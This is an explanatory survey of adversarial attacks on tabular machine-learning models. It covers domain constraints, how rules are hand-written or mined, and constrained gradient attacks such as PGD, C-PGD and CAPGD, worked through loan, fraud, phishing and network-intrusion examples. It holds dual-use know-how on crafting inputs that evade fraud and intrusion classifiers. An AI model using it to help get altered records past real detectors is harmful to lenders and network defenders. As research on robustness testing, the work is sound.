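# Realistic adversarial examples: domain constraints, valid features and the stealth of altered data

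## Adversarial examples and records that could not exist

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook cases, a change to a photograph that is too faint for people to see makes a network misclassify a panda it had recognised before. Many models in daily use instead score loan applications, card payments, web pages or network traffic, and they receive each case as a row of values that depend on one another. For example, a borrower's monthly instalment follows from the size of the loan, the interest rate and the term. An attack that changes these values as freely as pixels can produce a row that no borrower could have produced. Such a row breaks what researchers call domain constraints, the rules that every genuine record in a field satisfies. Work on realistic adversarial examples starts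 from the question of whether fooling a model with an impossible row means anything.

### The model, the record and the attacker

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loans into "will repay" or "will default", or network connections into "benign" or "malicious". Each input is a feature vector, or record, which is a list of values in a fixed order. These values are pixel brightnesses for a photograph, while for a loan they include the amount, rate, term and borrower's income. Categories must also be converted to numbers, usually by one-hot encoding, which gives each possible category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the right answers.

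NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the early known cases of adversarial examples to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's prediction arbitrarily by adding an imperceptible perturbation (the difference between the altered input and the original) to a picture. Many of the same altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The field took its working definition from this research on images.

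An attacker's options depend heavily on how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's design, its parameters and the training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST says it is studied because it tests a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers can estimate what they need from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, or they can build a substitute model and use the adversarial examples that fool it against the real one. Some use simpler methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images.

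### How an attack finds its perturbation

The standard formulation is short. Take a classifier f and a record x whose true label is y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition requires the output to be wrong. The right-hand condition limits the perturbation's norm, a single number for its size, to at most ε. Suppose an attack raises one feature by 0.1 and another by 0.3. The L0 norm, which counts changed features, is 2; the L∞ norm, the largest single change, is 0.3; and the L2 norm, the straight-line distance, is about 0.32. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) call this two-part definition the most common and note that it comes from image data.

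*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a small δ can be enough. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n features moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the model's score shifts by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of features even though none moves by more than ε, and a photograph has a great many features. The paper uses the same idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on neural networks.

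Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version that takes many small steps instead of one. They argued from their experiments that an attacker who uses only gradients will hardly do better. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it runs as a loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each feature, this gives the direction of change that makes the model's output worse.
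2. Move every feature a small fixed distance α in that direction.
3. Project. If the result has left the allowed set around the original record, replace it with the nearest point inside. Under an L∞ bound, this means cutting back any feature that has moved by more than ε.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

Researchers usually report either the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that fool the model, or robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The two add up to 100% if every attack starts from an input that the model classified correctly. Neither figure depends on whether the altered input could exist.

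### What the recipe takes from images

The allowed set in step 3 is the only part of the loop specific to images. Mądry and colleagues choose that set to capture "perceptual similarity", which introduces assumptions that are harmless for photographs but wrong for most tables.

One assumption is that the attacker can change every feature independently. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, trace this to the habit of demonstrating attacks on images, where it is true. It is not true of a borrower, who can restate an income or ask for a different loan term but cannot edit the credit bureau's records, or of a network intruder, who has no direct control over how long packets take to travel to a server and back.

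Any combination of pixel values also makes an image. If a pixel ends up brighter than white, the attacker cuts it back to white, and the result is still an image, though it may be noisy. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts this with tables, which mix continuous, whole-number and categorical columns, each with its own range. Cutting values back to their ranges is not enough to make an altered row valid. PGD shifts one-hot columns like any others, so a card can become partly Visa and partly Mastercard, as in an example from *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

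Network traffic provides the clearest case. Most internet traffic uses one of two protocols, TCP or UDP. TCP opens a connection between two machines and later closes it, and its packets mark such events with single bits called flags. UDP sends messages without setting up a connection. The standard that defines it, the RFC Editor's *User Datagram Protocol*, gives the message header four fields (source port, destination port, length and checksum), none of which can hold a flag. Intrusion detectors typically work on flow records, which summarise an exchange of packets and often have columns for both the protocol and the TCP flags. In unaltered data, the flag columns of a UDP flow are always 0. PGD has no step that keeps them at 0, so it raises them if the gradient points upwards. The altered record then describes a UDP flow with TCP flags, possibly with a fractional value such as 0.1.

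The norm is also used as a stand-in for whether a person would notice the change. This is reasonable for photographs. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to a smaller one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the phenomenon with two pictures that look identical to the eye. In a loan file, however, a change with a small norm can still matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, so the L0 norm is 1, but the risk of the loan really is different, and a model that now rejects the applicant has not made a mistake. The idea of an unnoticed change hardly applies to network data because, as Grini,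 Taheri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, human perception plays no part in handling it.

Specialists have known about these problems for some time. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) objected that attacks were tuned to human perception, assumed full control over the features and ignored the rules of the domain. They still used a norm, but to count changed features, because an intruder may control only a few. Evaluation practice has changed more slowly. In November 2026, Silva, Maia and colleagues were still objecting, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, to evaluations that generate invalid examples and score them with the rest. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, a study of attacks on network intrusion data from the same month, does not cover rules that link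 several features, which it leaves to future work.

### The argument against impossible records

The case for ignoring such examples has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A record that breaks a rule of its field cannot arise honestly.
2. A system that checks the rule can therefore discard the record before the model processes it.
3. So an attack's success with such a record says little about the risk to the model in use.

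Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) argue that impossible samples pose no risk because "any vigilant system could simply discard" them. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about finance, where a record that breaks the rules "can be rejected before model inference". Grini and colleagues add that inflated success rates may lead defenders to put their effort in the wrong place.

The premise about honest records holds as long as the rule is right. The premise about discarding is weaker than it looks, because it covers only what a system could do. A lender is protected only if someone knows the rule, writes a check for it and runs that check before the model. Evidence is needed to establish what real data checks catch.

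How much this matters depends on how the record is created. A network attacker sends packets, and a program on the defender's side computes the flow record from them. If that program works properly, no traffic will make it output a UDP flow with TCP flags, so the conclusion holds even if nobody checks the record. With an online loan form, an impossible record can reach the model if the applicant can type in the instalment or a broker's software can submit the whole row, and only a check will stop it.

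If nearly all of an attack's successes are impossible records, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the attack may just be bad at producing valid ones. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on data from Lending Club, a US online lender, using a relative of PGD with no rules built in, and then threw out every altered record that broke a rule. Averaged over three runs, 3.7 records survived the filter and changed the model's prediction, about one in a thousand of those that had changed it before filtering. Next they built the instalment rule into the attack and let it alter only fields that a borrower can influence. Under the same norm bound, the count rose to 2,832.3, so the first attack's low count was due to how rarely it produced valid records.

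### Valid, realizable, plausible, imperceptible

"Realistic" can mean several things, which a loan application can illustrate. A borrower applies for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, which makes the monthly instalment $332.14, and then alters the application so that the model will approve it. The altered application is *valid* if the instalment still follows from the amount, rate and term, and the borrower has changed only fields that a borrower can change. It is *realizable* if the borrower can file it with the documents the lender requires and still get a loan worth having. It is *plausible* if a loan officer who sees only the altered version finds nothing odd in it. It is *imperceptible* if the officer cannot tell it from the original when comparing them side by side.

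Faint noise on a photograph usually has all of these properties, so one norm bound could stand for all of them. A change to a loan form can have some and lack others. Suppose the borrower asks for $9,000 instead and the instalment falls to $298.93. That application is valid, realizable and plausible, but anyone who compares it with the original will see the difference. Adding one dollar to the instalment and changing nothing else is a far smaller change, but it makes the application invalid. Doubling the stated income may break no rule of arithmetic and may look ordinary to the officer, but the borrower cannot produce matching payslips if the lender asks for them.

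## What makes an altered record valid, and where the rules come from

Researchers need all of a dataset's rules to tell valid adversarial examples from invalid ones, but datasets rarely come with a list of them. Some researchers write the rules from their knowledge of the field, while others use an algorithm to extract them from the data. Both methods produce some rules that a few genuine records break and miss others that every genuine record obeys.

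### Fixed features, ranges and relations

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of rule: immutability, boundaries, type and feature relationships. Boundary and type rules both apply to one feature at a time, so they can be combined, leaving three groups.

*Immutable features* are those that the attacker cannot change. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) treat the features that Lending Club controls as immutable. For Windows programs, they identified the immutable features from Microsoft's description of the file format.

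*Type and range rules* set whether a single feature holds a whole number, a real number or a category, and its minimum and maximum values. TabularBench, a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, has a file that lists each column's type, its lowest and highest accepted values, and whether the attacker can modify it. One-hot encoding adds the rule that exactly one of a categorical feature's columns holds a 1. These rules follow from how the features were encoded, so whoever prepared the dataset already knows them.

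*Relations* tie several features together. A web address is at least as long as the host name inside it. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a paper that presents an attack on tabular models, gives the example of a page whose links are all empty, so 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. Some relations exist only because of how developers compute the features. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a dissertation written with a Luxembourg bank, gives the example of a customer's payment history, where the smallest transaction should be lower than the average one. The correct rule is "no higher than", because the two are equal for a customer with a single transaction.

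### Rules for everyone and limits on one attacker

Range rules and relations are domain constraints in the strict sense because they apply to every record, whoever produced it. Immutability instead restricts how a record may be changed, so checking it requires the original record. For example, a credit score of 700 is a valid value, but one cannot tell from the record alone whether an attacker raised it from 650.

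Published rule sets often mix rules that every valid record must meet with rules that limit only the attacker. For a dataset of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers), Simonetto and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections and that a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes. The first rule limits only this attacker, since plenty of genuine traffic has fewer connections than a given botnet flow. The second is meant to apply to all traffic, but 1,500 bytes is the usual Ethernet setting rather than a limit in TCP or UDP, and some networks use larger packets.

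The attacker's budget is a further limit, and the person running the evaluation chooses it. If Ω stands for the set of rules and ⊨ for "satisfies", a constrained attack looks for a perturbation δ that fools the model and meets two conditions:

x + δ ⊨ Ω and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Being valid and staying within the perturbation budget are independent conditions. Changing a loan application from $10,000 with an instalment of $332.14 to $20,000 with an instalment of $664.29 keeps it valid, but the change may far exceed the budget. Adding one dollar to the instalment alone fits almost any budget but makes the application invalid.

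Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) also separate domain constraints from what they call adversarial constraints, which describe what the attacker wants to achieve. An attacker disguising a flood of traffic meant to knock out a server, for example, still needs it to be a flood. In the paper's network data, flows of this class have packet rates between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers keep the attack within that range. A slower flow would still be possible traffic, but it might no longer knock out the server. The limit therefore concerns whether the record is realizable, not whether it is valid.

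### The instalment rule in numbers

The annuity formula gives the fixed monthly payment that repays a loan with interest over its term. With L for the amount, R for the monthly interest rate and T for the number of months, the instalment is

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

Take a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months:

1. (1 + R)ᵀ is 1.01 to the 36th power, or 1.43077.
2. The top of the fraction, multiplied by L, is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 = 143.077.
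3. The bottom is 1.43077 − 1 = 0.43077.
4. The instalment is 143.077 / 0.43077 = 332.14.

Suppose an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 and leaves the other three values unchanged. The formula gives an instalment of $315.54 for the smaller loan, but the record still holds $332.14, so it breaks the rule by about $16.60.

The rule shows that the four values contradict one another, but not which of them is wrong. Lowering the instalment to $315.54 would repair the record. Raising the rate to about 1.3% a month would also repair it, but the lender sets the rate and the borrower cannot change it. A term of just under 34 months would fit too, but Lending Club's loans run for either 36 or 60 months. The fixed features and the type rules therefore leave lowering the instalment as the only repair.

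The formula gives $332.1431, but a lender rounds this to $332.14, so a rule that requires exact equality would reject the original loan. TabularBench has an equality rule with an adjustable tolerance for such cases. A tolerance of one cent accepts the original loan and still rejects the altered one, while a tolerance of $20 would accept both.

Rules are also easy to state loosely. Simonetto and colleagues print the annuity formula correctly, but elsewhere in the paper they illustrate domain constraints with a simpler rule, that the total credit amount equals the monthly payment times the number of months. For this loan, 36 payments of $332.14 come to $11,957.04, which is the total the borrower repays, so the rule holds only if "credit amount" includes the interest. Applying it to the amount borrowed would mean rejecting every loan that carries interest.

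### A grammar for the rules

To let one attack work in many fields, Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language in which a user can write the rules of any dataset. Its grammar has two lines:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁ … ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A rule ω is two rules joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison between two numerical expressions, or a statement that a feature takes one of a list of values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression ψ is a constant c, a feature f of the altered record, a feature's original value xᵢ, or two expressions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

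Most of the rules so far fit easily:

- The host name rule is host_length ≤ url_length.
- The grammar has no "if", but "or" can replace it. "If the protocol is UDP, the TCP flag is 0" becomes (udp = 0) ∨ (flag = 0).
- A one-hot encoding of three card types is visa + mastercard + other = 1, together with a rule that each column is in {0, 1}.
- An immutable feature equals its original value: score = x_score. The botnet rule that connections cannot fall is connections ≥ x_connections.

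The last pair shows why the grammar includes xᵢ, which lets the language express limits on the attacker as well as rules for everyone.

The instalment rule does not fit as printed. It raises 1 + R to the power T, and the grammar has no powers. There is a way round this, because a power with a fixed whole exponent is just repeated multiplication and T takes only two values. One can write the formula out once for 36 months and once for 60, and join the two versions with "or":

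(T = 36 ∧ I = …) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = …).

If borrowers could choose any number of months, the list would have to cover every possible term. The rule also requires R to be a monthly rate, so a yearly rate such as 12% must first be divided by 12.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a more general form, g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any function of the features, including one that raises them to powers. It writes an equality as two inequalities. This form covers more rules, but users get less help writing them, and some attack algorithms also need g to have a usable gradient.

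### Records that test the definition

A domain constraint holds for every genuine record. Several rules in common use do not meet that standard.

Simonetto and colleagues set the minimum and maximum of each Lending Club feature to the extreme values in their training data. A borrower who earns one dollar more than anyone in those 915,000 loans therefore counts as invalid. These limits are a reasonable way to keep an attack near the training data, but a record outside them can be rare but genuine.

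A validity rule must specify what happens when a value is missing. According to the documentation of TDDA, a Python tool for checking data, the widely used table library Pandas turns a whole-number column into real numbers if it contains blanks. A strict rule that the column must hold whole numbers can then reject honest data, so TDDA's default check is looser. Rules that compare values have a similar problem. In ordinary computer arithmetic, any "equal to" or "at least" comparison with a missing number is false, so an application with the income left blank fails the rule "income is at least 0". Filling the gaps can make things worse. If a developer replaces missing instalments with the column's average, the filled rows break the annuity formula even though no attacker was involved.

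Sometimes a missing value must follow a rule. In a dataset of 45,000 bank clients, used to predict who will buy a service, the outcome of the previous marketing campaign is "unknown" exactly when nobody had contacted the client before. An attack that changes "unknown" to "success" for such a client creates an invalid record.

The share of records that comply with a rule doesn't show whether breaking the rule is impossible or only uncommon. To tell, one has to know why the rule holds. Deutch and Frost wrote four rules for the bank data, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many records comply with each. One rule is that students are single and at most 35 years old, and 0.2% of records break it. A student can be married or 40 years old. Another rule is that clients in administrative jobs have a secondary education, and 100.0% of records comply. This rule is just as weak, because a university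 graduate can take an administrative job.

The rule that a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months reflects what the lender offers. TabularBench's documentation uses this rule to show how a user can edit a rule set, and the edited version also allows 48 months. If the lender introduced 48-month loans, every one of them would break the old rule. Unlike rules based on arithmetic, rules based on company policy need someone to keep them up to date.

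### Rules written by experts

Experts write rules using documents such as a file format or a network standard, the definitions of the features, and the data itself. They can include rules that no sample would reliably reveal and explain why each one should hold. However, this is laborious and must be repeated for every dataset. Ben-Tov and colleagues had ready-made rules for the bank data but had to derive their own for a dataset of phishing pages.

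Experts can also be wrong about how a feature was computed. One rule for the phishing pages is that the share of empty or self-referring links and the share of external links add up to at most 1. About 0.1% of the records break this rule, even though it looks like pure arithmetic. Either the two groups of links overlap on some pages or the dataset contains errors, and the rule alone isn't enough to tell which.

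### Valiant's algorithm

Algorithms that extract rules from data are called miners. The simplest one in this field comes from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every rule that can be written in its rule language and deletes any that a real record breaks. It doesn't need examples of impossible records, which ordinary datasets don't contain.

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate it with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. In a loan file, x₁ could be "this is a joint application" and x₂ "the form lists a second income". The possible rules are clauses, each a pair of alternatives of which at least one must be true. There are four, and each rejects exactly one of the four possible records. Suppose that the data contains two records, (no, no) and (yes, yes):

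| Clause | The one record it rejects | After (no, no) | After (yes, yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | (no, no) | deleted | deleted |
| x₁ or not x₂ | (no, yes) | kept | kept |
| not x₁ or x₂ | (yes, no) | kept | kept |
| not x₁ or not x₂ | (yes, yes) | kept | deleted |

The two surviving clauses mean that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so an application lists a second income if and only if it is a joint one. That may well be the true rule, but if there are joint applicants without an income and none appeared in the data, the algorithm has learned a false rule and will reject their records. One such record in the data would have removed the clause that requires a joint application to list a second income.

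The method also works for features with more than two values. In another example from the paper, one feature is the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the other is the service (SSH, NTP or DNS). From four records, the algorithm learns that SSH occurs only with TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with either.

Real numbers need an extra step because they have too many possible values to list. Sheatsley and colleagues group them into ranges and treat each range as a single value, so the rules can't detect a change that stays within a range. For example, if loans of $9,500 and $10,000 fall in the same range, changing an application from one amount to the other doesn't affect which clauses it satisfies.

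The number of possible clauses grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep the search manageable on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections, the team cut the features from 41 to 11. The search then took three minutes, but their model's accuracy fell from 77% to 70%.

Some of the rules it found there match what specialists know. For instance, if the other machine refuses a TCP connection, the flow carries 0 bytes of data. Other rules describe the attacks that happened to be in the dataset. One of these, which no protocol requires, was that flows with a certain connection error, aimed at one particular service, spread across many destinations. Attackers produce this pattern when they look for open services.

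### Sound and complete rule sets

A rule set is *sound* if it rejects every impossible record and *complete* if it accepts every genuine one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a rule set that rejects everything is sound and an empty one, which accepts everything, is complete.

A small grid in the same paper's appendix shows the trade-off between them. One feature takes the values A, B, C or D and the other 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 16 possible records. The data contains four of them: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1). The key setting is k, the number of values listed in each half of a clause.

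- With k = 1, only one clause survives: the first feature is D or the second is 4. It accepts 7 of the 16 records, including the unseen (D, 2), (D, 3) and (D, 4).
- With k = 2, the rules also reject (D, 2) and (D, 3), which leaves 5.
- With k = 3, each clause rejects a single record, so the rules accept the 4 records in the data and nothing else.

At k = 3 the algorithm has memorised its training data. Such rules are certainly sound if the data is clean, but they reject every genuine record that is new. If (D, 4) is rare but real, k = 3 wrongly rejects it, whereas k = 1 and k = 2 wrongly accept it if it is impossible. We can't tell which is the case from the four records. The rules in the example with two yes-or-no features also memorise the data, because they accept only the two records in it.

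Sheatsley and colleagues prove that their method gives sound rules when it considers the full set of clauses, but they ran their experiments with k = 1, which gives up that guarantee. They chose the loosest rules in order to study the attacker with the most freedom. Even these rules rejected some genuine records when they were learned from training data and applied to separate test data: 0.45% in a phishing dataset and 1.7% in NSL-KDD. A rising rate of violations could, as they suggest, warn network operators that traffic patterns have changed, but the same violations are false alarms for anyone who uses the rules to throw out impossible records.

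### Denial constraints

Database researchers developed a more expressive kind of rule. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold at once, and its conditions can compare a record x with another record x′ from the same table:

for all x and x′: not (p₁ and p₂ and … ).

Each condition p compares a feature of x with a feature of x′, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥.

Applied to loans, one such rule would be that no loan has the same rate and term as another, an amount that is no larger, and yet a higher instalment:

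not (R = R′ and T = T′ and L ≤ L′ and I > I′).

Let x be the altered application, for $9,500 with an instalment of $332.14. Let x′ be a genuine loan of $9,800 on the same terms, with an instalment of $325.50. All four conditions hold, so the rule rejects x without using the annuity formula. If the only loan available for comparison is the original $10,000 loan, the instalments are equal and the altered record passes. Such comparisons can enforce many consequences of the formula, but they cannot express the formula itself because they contain no arithmetic.

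The bank data provides a real instance. Its rule on earlier campaigns forbids a client from having no previous contacts and a known outcome:

not (previous = 0 and outcome ≠ unknown).

This can be written as a comparison between two records, where x′ is a client with no previous contacts and an unknown outcome. The rule is then "not (previous = previous′ and outcome ≠ outcome′)". It is correct for that x′, but it would be wrong if x′ were a client whom the bank had contacted twice, since people contacted equally often can react differently. So for each rule, Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the comparison records for which the data violates the rule least often. They also rank the rules, preferring short ones with wide support, because pairing every rule with every training record would produce far too many checks.

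Valiant's algorithm is a *hard* miner, which means it keeps a rule only if every training record obeys it. One typing error in a million loans is enough to delete a correct rule. *Soft* miners tolerate a small share of exceptions, and Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed up to 1% for each rule. This keeps correct rules despite errors in the data, but it also lets in rules that only usually hold, like the one about students. Because a record has to pass every rule, thousands of rules that each reject a few genuine records can together reject a good many.

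### How the two kinds of mined rules compare

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared rules from Valiant's algorithm with denial constraints on 1,500 test records from the bank data. They measured completeness by counting how many of these records each rule set accepted. Soundness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all impossible records, so they used the four rules by Deutch and Frost as a reference. In each record that a rule set had accepted, they changed a value at random to break one of the four rules, then checked whether the rule set now rejected the record. The F1 score combines completeness and soundness and is high only if both are.

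| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, best F1 | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

A set of 100 denial constraints did about as well as 51,000 of Valiant's clauses. The set with the best F1 score caught three quarters of the corrupted records but also rejected more than one in nine genuine ones. The largest set caught all the corrupted records but rejected most of the genuine ones too.

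This is good evidence that denial constraints are the more useful of the two in practice, but weaker evidence about the methods themselves. Ben-Tov and colleagues could run Valiant's algorithm only at its loosest setting, k = 1, which gives up soundness by design, because stricter settings took too long. They also chose the set of denial constraints that scored best on the same test records, which slightly inflates its score.

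The soundness figure deserves particular caution because it rests on four reference rules. One of these is half of another, and two (on students and administrative staff) describe habits that genuine clients may break. A miner is therefore scored as correct for rejecting a 40-year-old student, even though the record could be genuine. Random changes may also be easier to catch than the small, selected changes an attacker makes.

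On the phishing pages, the mined denial constraints captured coarse relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between the shares of different kinds of links. One likely reason is that the researchers, to save time, let the miner compare each feature only with the same feature in another record. It could not add two shares together.

The choice of rules strongly affects how vulnerable a model appears. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their attack under different sets of denial constraints. About 78% of the attacked records fooled the model and satisfied the rules when the set had an F1 score of 13%, compared with about 30% when it had a score of 80%. Some of that drop is a real improvement in the measurement, because the better set excludes more impossible records, but some probably comes from false rules that exclude possible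 ones. A success rate for "valid" adversarial examples therefore means little unless the study also reports how it obtained its rules and how many genuine records they reject.

### Rules from language models

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), who work on automatic data cleaning for spreadsheets, note that some existing mining methods mainly find candidate rules, which people still have to verify. Language models could do part of this work. A model trained on text about loans can propose the annuity formula from the column names alone. Valiant's algorithm and miners of denial constraints cannot produce that formula, however much data they are given.

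In 2026, Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz proposed a similar method called EVS, for "extract, verify, select", in *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*. A language model suggests rules based on the descriptions of a table's columns. Because they regard the model as a "noisy" stand-in for an expert, EVS then verifies the suggestions and selects among them. They designed it to make synthetic tables more realistic, not to test attacks.

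For attacks, verifying suggested rules would be the difficult step. Checking them against the data quickly catches a wrong annuity formula, because almost every loan would break it, but misses the mistaken rule that administrative staff have a secondary education, which sounds plausible and which the bank's records support.

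## How attack algorithms are made to obey the rules

A team that has written or mined the rules of its data can test its own model by running an attack that uses those rules to keep altered records valid, then counting how often the model gets the answer wrong. Because the team knows the model's parameters, it can give the attack white-box access and so test against a strong attacker. Many such attacks build on PGD, which repeatedly moves every feature a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss. They differ in whether they apply the rules in the loss, after each step, after the whole attack, or when choosing among many candidate records.

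### Why plain PGD breaks the rules

Equations are the hardest rules for an attack to obey. If the rate and term stay fixed, each loan amount has only one correct instalment. For the $10,000 loan with its instalment of $332.14, an attack that cuts the amount by $500 must also cut the instalment by $16.60. PGD picks each feature's direction from the gradient and gives every feature the same step, so it would make both changes only by coincidence.

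Rounding doesn't reliably fix the mixed categories that PGD produces, because it can undo the attack's change. A card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard becomes Visa, which may be its original value. Other rules give the attack no useful gradient to follow. In one dataset of web addresses, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. A tiny change to the count of either one usually doesn't affect whether the rule is met.

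In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tested the PGD attack on two neural networks, one for Lending Club loans and one for botnet traffic. PGD fooled the loan model on 22% of records and the botnet model on all of them, but every altered record broke the domain's rules. They then passed each altered record to Gurobi, an optimisation program, to find a nearby record that obeyed them. Gurobi always found one for the botnet data, but the model classified all of these correctly. For the loans, it found one within the permitted distance in only 2.4% of cases, and none of those fooled the model either.

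### Penalties in the loss

The same team then built the rules into the attack itself. C-PGD (constrained PGD) takes a record, the model's gradients and a rule set. It turns each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a = b | absolute value of a − b | The instalment is 332.14 but should be 315.54: 16.60 |
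| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts out of a total of 10: 2 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ tiny | 10 open accounts where the rule demands fewer than 10: τ |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller penalty | A term of 40 months where only 36 or 60 exist: min(4, 20) = 4 |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of the penalties | The impossible term and the 12 open accounts together: 4 + 2 = 6 |

The attack then looks for the perturbation δ, within the usual budget ε, that maximises the loss minus all the penalties:

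L(x + δ, y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

In the loan example the rate and term are fixed, so the annuity formula shrinks to I = 0.03321 · L, where L is now the loan amount. The penalty is |I − 0.03321 · L|. Suppose that the model responds to the amount but not to the instalment:

1. The original record satisfies the formula, so the penalty is zero and the first step is a plain PGD step. Say it lowers the amount to $9,500 and leaves the instalment at $332.14.
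2. The penalty is now 16.60. Its gradient pushes the instalment down. It also pushes the amount back up, but weakly, because each dollar of the amount changes the penalty by only 0.03321.
3. If the model's loss favours a lower amount more strongly than that, the amount doesn't go back up. To keep the numbers simple, hold it at $9,500 and let the instalment move in steps of $5. It goes to $327.14, $322.14, $317.14 and $312.14, then back to $317.14.

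The correct value, $315.54, lies between the last two, and the attack keeps stepping over it. Smaller steps narrow the gap but rarely close it. (Real attacks rescale the features, which changes the numbers but not the problem.)

Penalties helped. On the loan data, C-PGD found valid records within the budget for 62% of the originals and records that fooled the model for 22%, but it found records that met both conditions for only 9.85%. On the botnet data, it never succeeded.

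In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues published CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), which replaces C-PGD's fixed schedule for shrinking steps with one that depends on the attack's progress. It starts with large steps and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value found has stopped rising. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path. After every step, CAPGD repairs the record so that it satisfies the constraints written as equations. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, to reduce the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

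Across four datasets and five network designs, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where both C-PGD and an older gradient attack, LowProFool, failed. It also succeeded on every record where either of them did.

CAPGD still failed completely on the botnet data, which has 756 features and 360 rules. The team's own breakdown only partly supports the usual explanation, which is that every rule adds a term to the loss and the terms conflict. Most of the rules (324) are simple comparisons, such as that a minimum can't exceed a maximum. With only those rules in force, one network (TabNet) kept an accuracy of 95.3% under attack. With a random half of them it kept 84.5%, and with a tenth 43.0%, so the number of rules matters. But CAPGD also never fooled any of the five networks when the only rule was a single equation, which requires two sums, involving 90 features between them, to both equal the total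 number of packets sent.

### Recomputing dependent features

CAPGD's repair operator can easily correct the instalment. After a step lowers the amount to $9,500, the operator calculates the right-hand side of the annuity formula, $315.54, and writes it into the instalment column. The record then satisfies the formula again, and the amount stays at $9,500.

The repair works only on equations with a single feature on the left-hand side, so it can't fix the botnet rule about two sums. It can also leave other rules broken. Suppose the record has another column for the instalment as a share of a monthly income of $4,000. Correcting the instalment should lower that share from 8.3% to 7.9%, but if the operator calculates the share before correcting the instalment, the share stays at 8.3%. The new instalment may also exceed the perturbation budget, and bringing it back within the budget breaks the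 formula again.

Removing the repair made the attack much weaker on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy was 6.3% under the full attack and 30.4% without the repair. On phishing addresses and hospital records, removing it made almost no difference.

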